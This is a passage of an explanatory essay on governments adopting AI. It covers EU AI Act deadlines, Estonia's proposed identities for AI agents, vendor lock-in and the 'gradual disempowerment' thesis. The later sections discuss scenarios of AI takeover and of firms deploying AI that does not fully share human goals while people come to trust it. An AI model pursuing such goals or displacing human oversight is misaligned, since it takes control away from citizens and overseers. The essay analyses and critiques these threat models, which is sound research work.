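According to the amendment, the delay happened because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The delay fits the wider move towards lighter regulation, but the EU added a ban at the same time, so it did not weaken every part of the law.

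The later deadline for older systems could encourage governments to buy early. If a benefits office starts using a high-risk system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it has until August 2030 to comply with the high-risk rules. An office that starts a month later has to comply immediately.

### Estonia's identities for AI agents

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, approved a plan for "AI ID codes". People who want an AI assistant to act for them often have to give it complete access to their accounts and files. The codes would give the assistant limited powers instead, according to The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026).

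Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explains the design under discussion by comparing an AI agent with an accountant. An Estonian accountant already files a client's taxes under the accountant's own identity, with permissions the client has granted. Every system involved can distinguish the accountant from the client and identify what the accountant may do and when that authority ends. If an AI agent does the same job with the client's login, the systems cannot distinguish it from the client.

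Under the proposal, a person would get a second identity code for use by software, probably beginning with 9 and linked to the person's own code. The person could attach permissions to this second code and use it for one agent or several. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) stresses that the agents would not become legal persons or gain new rights.

With the digital identities Estonia plans for AI agents, someone could let an agent prepare a tax return but not submit it, or renew a prescription until the end of the year. If something went wrong, the records would distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. The government also wants to use the identities to track decisions by AI systems, according to Aldane (2026), in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*.

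The plan mostly concerns agents that act for citizens, but governments could apply the idea to their own agents. A benefits agency could let an agent approve claims up to €500 but not refuse any. The agent's authority could expire after a year unless a named official renewed it, so that the delegation would not continue by default.

Other countries would find the principle easier to copy than the complete model. Estonia already has a personal code that links records across public and private services, and its people are used to granting digital permissions. A country without these would have to build much more, and many people would object to a single number that connects so much of their lives. Detailed records of what agents do could also be used for surveillance.

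The identities would not show whether an agent's decision was right, and by making delegation safer, they could lead people and governments to delegate more. The added safety may justify more delegation if permissions are narrow and easy to withdraw. Estonia has not yet shown that the system works, so other governments should wait for results before copying it.

### Matching remedies to mechanisms

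**Publishing evaluations, including failures, can help governments learn.** Medicine offers some evidence for this. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by a US health institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials and main outcomes in advance. Other changes may have contributed, but registration makes it harder to hide a failure or choose a more flattering outcome afterwards.

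A government could similarly register each trial of a decision system, with its success measure and publication date. Trials take time and money, since a useful evaluation needs a comparison group and often has to follow people for months. The biggest problem is that politicians can end a trial before it produces results. In Iowa, Harvard researchers were still evaluating pretrial risk assessments when the governor set an earlier end date, and Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018) reported that the new timetable limited the research. Paying evaluators in advance and guaranteeing them access to data would at least let them publish what they had found, though politicians wouldn't have to act on it.

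**Rivals could agree to limit competition.** The global minimum tax suggests that such agreements can limit a race, although the exemption for American companies weakened it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This shows that two rivals can agree to limit delegation, but their statement included no inspections or penalties, so it is little evidence that such agreements change behaviour.

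Inspections to enforce an agreement cost money and may expose military secrets, and a government that keeps its promise could be at a disadvantage if its rival cheats. The strongest objection to agreements is that software is hard to check. A defence ministry can promise to keep a person in charge and later give that person only seconds to approve each decision. Agreements would probably work best for actions that outsiders can observe. They are unnecessary for most welfare systems, where governments hardly compete.

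To limit emulation, readiness indices, summits and advisory reports could state prominently which of their sponsors sell AI to governments. Disclosure would cost little, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this inflated their advice more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

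Disclosing sponsors still helps journalists and auditors, even if officials ignore the information. Wilton Park openly named Google as a partner in its May 2026 meeting, but disclosure doesn't supply advice that a sponsor leaves out. Organisers could also pay for a review by someone with nothing to sell, and index publishers could withhold credit for a strategy until the government has measured its results.

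**Agencies can limit lock-in by testing their exit from a supplier, keeping data portable and retaining staff.** In an exit test, an agency moves some of its work to another supplier or back to people, then measures the delay and the errors. EU financial rules require banks to have exit plans for important technology services and to test them. A test before the 2026 dispute over Claude would have helped US agencies find where they depended on Claude. A test takes staff time and may require a second contract. It can also give false confidence, because moving 1,000 claims in a planned test is much easier than moving 200,000 unexpectedly.

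Portable data lets a new supplier use the agency's records, instructions and past decisions. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company. Prices then fell for many of them, which suggests that portability strengthens customers' bargaining position. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers switch, and will ban switching charges from January 2027. But keeping data in a standard format costs agencies money, and the format can exclude useful new features. Data alone also can't reproduce what staff know about a system or the way a particular model responds to instructions.

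Keeping staff protects an agency even when no other supplier is suitable. In the earlier example, keeping 50 officials at €60,000 each would cost €3 million a year, or €15 per claim. The officials could decide a random tenth of all claims without seeing the system's answer, which would keep their skills current and help the agency find the system's errors. A simulator study of airline pilots suggests that practice matters. The pilots' basic hand-flying skills had mostly survived years of automation, but without it many had trouble tracking the aircraft's position and planning the next step.

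The strongest objection is that 50 officials could not replace the whole system. They could handle urgent cases and train others, but the agency would need months to rebuild its workforce. Keeping more people would protect it better but use up more of the savings that led it to automate. A finance ministry will be tempted to cut these jobs whenever the system has worked well for a few years, so the law might need to set a minimum number of officials.

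## What the spread of government AI means for human influence

A minister who hands benefit claims to an AI system probably wants to shorten queues, not reduce voters' influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many such choices could still leave people with little say over their governments, because AI would remove some of the reasons governments look after people. They offer an argument rather than data, so each step needs checking.

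### Why states have needed people

Governments have reasons besides elections to pay attention to their people. Even a dictatorship needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. When nationalist troops seized Berlin in March 1920, workers went on strike, many officials ignored the new rulers' orders, and the coup collapsed within days.

Being needed by the state has also helped people win the vote. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men under 21 to fight in Vietnam. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud regards liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and in war.

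AI could reduce each of these needs. Personal income tax and social security contributions raise about half of tax revenue in OECD countries, but a government whose economy ran on AI could tax company profits instead. Software can also do officials' work.

Surveillance may change the most. Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy* that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end of the regime, about one for every 60 inhabitants. At that rate, a country of 60 million would need a million people to watch the rest, and any of them might warn a friend or stop cooperating. An AI system that reads messages and listens to calls could do much of this work with a small staff.

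Kulveit and colleagues argue that states are pushed to adopt AI by competition with other countries, the prospect of more efficient administration and the wish for control. Each matters most in a different part of government. Competition is strongest in defence, the hope of recovering money drove Australia's Robodebt scheme, and less democratic countries imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Only the governments buying surveillance AI had an obvious interest in weakening the public's influence, though the others could weaken it by accident.

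A loss of influence in one area can also spread to others. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, ministers would have good reason to listen to those companies first, even if every adult could still vote.

### What oil states suggest

States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing comparison. A government funded by oil can avoid taxing its people and has less need to bargain with them. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross studied data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Ross suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduced public demand for a say in government, and that oil money also paid for stronger security forces.

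Later research by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed. They followed countries over much longer periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect far more of the profits. If they are right, the comparison with AI depends on who gets the profits. A government that taxed AI companies heavily would resemble an oil state, while one that failed to tax them would be short of money and might depend on the companies' favour.

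*Position* (2026) recommends that governments pass a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, while they still have an incentive to look after people. The tax could pay for pensions and benefits, but it would also let the state raise money without relying on its people, which weakens that incentive.

*Position* also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for free health care and many government jobs. Saudis cannot vote out their government, but most live in reasonable comfort.

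People's political influence doesn't always depend on how much the state needs them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still taxes its people heavily and needs them as workers. In the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. Both economies depend on their work, but they have almost no political influence, because employers can replace them and the state can send them home. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is all that crucial. Oil states make it plausible that a new democracy would struggle to establish itself in a state that doesn't need its people's money, but they are much weaker evidence that an old democracy would collapse.

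### Comfort without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, although they may be richer than before. In the absolute kind, they can no longer secure what they need to live. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while ordinary people's share of income falls from 60% to 12%. Their total income would double, but it would halve if their share fell to 3%.

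Saudi citizens' position is fairly close to relative disempowerment, and many people might accept it. But it is risky, because people who can't influence their government have to rely on its goodwill to keep the payments coming. Duvenaud expects that if everyone lived on a state income, many would feel forced to become full-time activists, since pressing the government for more would be their only way to get ahead. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the most extreme case to "cattle in an industrial farm".

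*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. By this definition, a country whose voters can still dismiss the government and withdraw its AI systems is not permanently disempowered, no matter how much of the work AI does there.

### What copying adds

East Germany shows how much other countries can matter to people with little influence at home. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. Many of those who stayed watched West German television and could see how their neighbours lived. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. Tens of thousands escaped, and protests grew in East Germany. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that for decades departures had weakened the opposition by removing the regime's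 critics, but that in 1989 they strengthened it.

For East Germany, West Germany was an example, a refuge and a rival. Other countries would be less able to play these roles if most governments adopted similar AI systems that were hard to challenge and reduced governments' need for people. A citizen who wanted caseworkers to decide benefit claims again would have no country to cite as an example. Rivalry would also restrain governments less, because a state that loses its engineers to a freer neighbour suffers badly only if it can't get AI to do the engineering.

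People who wanted to leave could also find fewer places to go. West Germany's growing economy had jobs for the people who arrived. A country with little use for its own workers might admit fewer foreign ones, although many countries accept refugees without expecting economic gain.

Copying can have these effects even if it doesn't make the people of any single country more likely to lose their influence. Suppose that chance is 30% in each of ten countries. If the countries' fates are independent, the chance that all ten populations lose their influence is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. If the ten copy three leaders and share their fates, the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If all ten copy one leader, it is 30%. The expected number of countries where people lose their influence is three in every case, but copying makes it far more likely that no country is left as an alternative.

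Not all of this reasoning comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| States serve people partly because they need them | Kulveit and colleagues |
| AI reduces that need, and states have strong incentives to adopt it | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Losing influence over the economy weakens influence over the state | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Governments copy each other's decision systems | Diffusion research, with good evidence for pretrial scores but little for AI agents |
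| Copying removes examples, refuges and rivals | An inference from the other steps, which nobody appears to have tested |

*Why do we need social singularity?* gives a reason to doubt the last step. It argues that gradual scenarios assume a fairly uniform rollout leading to "global and permanent" disempowerment, but the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions and will probably adopt AI at different speeds. Using the same suppliers won't remove these differences, since two countries could run the same model while only one of them lets people appeal to a human. The alternatives would disappear only if governments copied how much others delegate to AI and their weak safeguards, as well as their software.

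### Four questions about a system

Four questions help to separate systems that threaten people's influence from those that mainly risk unfair or mistaken decisions.

| System | Does it decide or advise? | Does it reduce the state's need for people? | Can the government withdraw it? | Do many states share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk score | Advises or sets a default | Hardly | Yes, and some have | Common in the United States, with several rival tools |
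| Automated benefits system | Often decides | Yes, for caseworkers | Only slowly once the caseworkers have left | Mostly separate national systems |
| Surveillance platform | Usually flags people for officers | Yes, for police and informants | Yes, but it may not want to | Many countries buy from a few exporters |
| AI agent that drafts rules | Advises, at least formally | Slightly, for lawyers and policy staff | Yes, but its rules stay in force | Few so far |

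A court that uses risk scores needs the public about as much as it did before, since judges, lawyers and jailers all keep their jobs. Legislatures have also shown that they can reduce a score's authority. The scores still deserve close scrutiny, because a bad one can keep someone in jail.

Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt, did enormous harm, but Australians could still complain, sue and vote, and the government eventually ended it. A system that replaced most caseworkers would remove people who sometimes warn the public, such as a clerk who sees hundreds of families receive false debts and tells a journalist. Software would not raise the alarm unless someone had designed it to.

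**Surveillance platforms** threaten people's influence most, even though an officer usually makes the final decision, so the delegation scale is a poor guide to disempowerment by itself. Page cites *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of government purchases of facial recognition in China. It found that local unrest increased demand for the technology and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

Governments cannot control people through surveillance alone. East Germany was one of the most closely watched countries in the world, but when about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces held back. A government with better surveillance would still need people to make arrests, though it might need far fewer if it could find the organisers before a march began.

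In April 2025 the Emirati cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help write and update laws, and officials expected it to cut the time needed by up to 70%. A minister can reject any draft, so the software is formally only advisory. But if it produced 400 pages of amendments a week and parliament had five lawyers to check them, each lawyer would have to read 80 pages a week on top of other work. Most of the text could become law without anyone having thought hard about it. The government could switch the software off quickly, but replacing the laws it had drafted might take years.

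AI advice can also shift decisions less visibly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Such teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects people's values less well than human work. Suppose one ministry's staff write policy with an assistant that favours goals that are easy to measure. If their papers arrive first and look thorough, other ministries may copy the method, and policy will drift towards measurable goals even though people still sign every page. *Who's in Charge?* does not treat all deference to AI as a problem, and an official loses nothing by accepting correct advice on a tax rule.

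### Did people have much influence to begin with?

The argument starts from the claim that governments and economies are already roughly aligned with human interests. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* casts doubt on this claim. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when majorities disagree with economic elites or organised interests, "they generally lose".

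Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien read the same data differently. They found that most middle-income and most rich Americans wanted the same thing on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. This suggests that ordinary Americans have had some influence, though it can't show how often they got what they wanted only because richer people wanted it too.

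If institutions were already weak, people would have less influence to lose but also fewer ways to defend it. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* stresses the second point and argues that weak institutions would let dependence on AI grow faster. It builds on a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which human inefficiency leads to more delegation, delegation erodes people's abilities, and resistance then becomes impossible. The evidence in *Preconditions* is mostly about declining American schools, news media and government, so it doesn't establish that weaker institutions delegate more. Researchers could test this by comparing how much authority strong and weak democracies give to similar AI systems.

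### Slow change and the chance to respond

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change much more slowly. They think institutions provide stability and also need serious reform. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption lags decades behind invention in safety-critical work.

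Much of the evidence on government fits this view. Most documented systems advise officials, and many never get beyond a pilot. But even if change is slow, people may not respond to it. If an agency replaces 3% of its remaining staff with software every year, mostly as people retire, it will have replaced about 46% of its original staff after 20 years without any layoffs to protest. Some governments also move much faster than their bureaucracies would choose, as the United Arab Emirates is trying to do.

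Kapoor and colleagues also warn against protecting the status quo for its own sake. That is a fair objection to keeping thousands of officials merely so that the state still needs them. Taxpayers would pay for slower services, and officials can use their power to refuse for bad ends as well as good. It is easier to justify a smaller group who check decisions and could take over urgent cases.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that a coup or a sudden AI takeover may leave no time to react, but a gradual process should become easier to understand as it unfolds, and advanced AI could help people correct it. Some of the necessary work can probably wait, but governments should start measuring now because they can't go back later and record how decisions were made before automation. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human and AI influence over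 time. For a benefits office, this could include how often officials overrule the software and how many claims staff could decide without it.

### Voters and organised resistance

Voters have already helped bring down governments and roll back decision systems, so a steady loss of human influence is far from certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the scenario for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would watch passively. It points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. It adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

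The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, but their protests may have had a larger political effect. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the Swing Riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote the following year. In 2023, Hollywood writers won limits on how studios use AI after striking for almost five months.

The studios gave way partly because they needed writers, though, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. A vote, by contrast, counts whether or not the voter has a job. But voting works only if the losing side obeys the result and the winners can carry out their promises. A new government might promise to return benefit decisions to people and find that it has no trained staff, or that its own advisers can no longer explain how the system works. Voters are therefore in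 a better position to set limits early, while the state still depends on people to do the work.

### AI on the citizens' side

Citizens can use AI too. Page describes Operação Serenata de Amor, a project that Brazilian activists launched in 2016. Its software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. People could also ask an AI agent to compare a minister's statement with the evidence and with the minister's earlier statements.

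Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones. They improved about as much as people do with ordinary internet searches. The result is encouraging, especially for anyone who worries that chatbots mislead voters, but it doesn't show that AI gives citizens an advantage they lacked before.

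Appeals may be a better opportunity. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses 20,000 people a year, 10% of them appeal, and 80% of those win. Only 1,600 get their money. If a free AI assistant helped half of the 20,000 to appeal, 8,000 would win at the same success rate. This depends on an appeals body that can handle five times as many cases and reaches its own judgement, and on an assistant that works for the claimant. Page warns that AI companies could shape their models to favour particular interests.

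Better information also helps citizens less when their government no longer needs to respond to them. Rosie can expose a false expense claim, but a court, a parliament or voters still have to punish it. AI that strengthens citizens is therefore likely to help most where courts, parliaments and elections already work.

### Power in the hands of a few

Many critics think it more likely that a few people will gain power than that everyone will lose it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar, ranks this among the world's most pressing problems. Her short version, *New 80k problem profile*, argues that automation makes human labour less valuable, lets small groups command large AI workforces and could give one AI developer a huge lead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which America still holds elections and candidates compete to offer the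 nicest payments, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions why the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would lose control themselves. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, these leaders could ask a truthful AI adviser whether current policies would lead to disaster. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to sustain an agreement to hold back. The paper puts the chance of all humans losing power despite such reliable AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from unreliable AI, which it describes as a rough guess.

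Everyone could still lose power in a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. In this scenario, firms would gain by deploying AI that is useful but doesn't quite share human goals. People would come to accept this, prefer AI that reassures them, and treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. The notes describe the scenario as perhaps plausible but not convincing. They also include the objection that handing decisions to AI isn't bad in itself, since a system that served people's interests could govern better than selfish or incompetent humans. Voters would still need a way to check that it served them, and to remove it if it stopped.

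*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the danger lies in AI changing how all states work, beyond the control of law, politics and citizens, rather than in bad states having AI. This is possible, but recent events don't fit it very well. American agencies replaced Claude within months of the president's order to stop using it, so politicians still controlled which AI their government used.

For now, the evidence better supports the worry that a few powerful people will take control than the worry that everyone will lose influence. The early stages of either would look much the same to most citizens, with fewer officials who can refuse an order and fewer decisions that citizens can challenge. Copying could also spread oligarchy from one country to others, because a leader who sees a neighbour govern successfully without officials or soldiers who might refuse orders could buy the same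 system.
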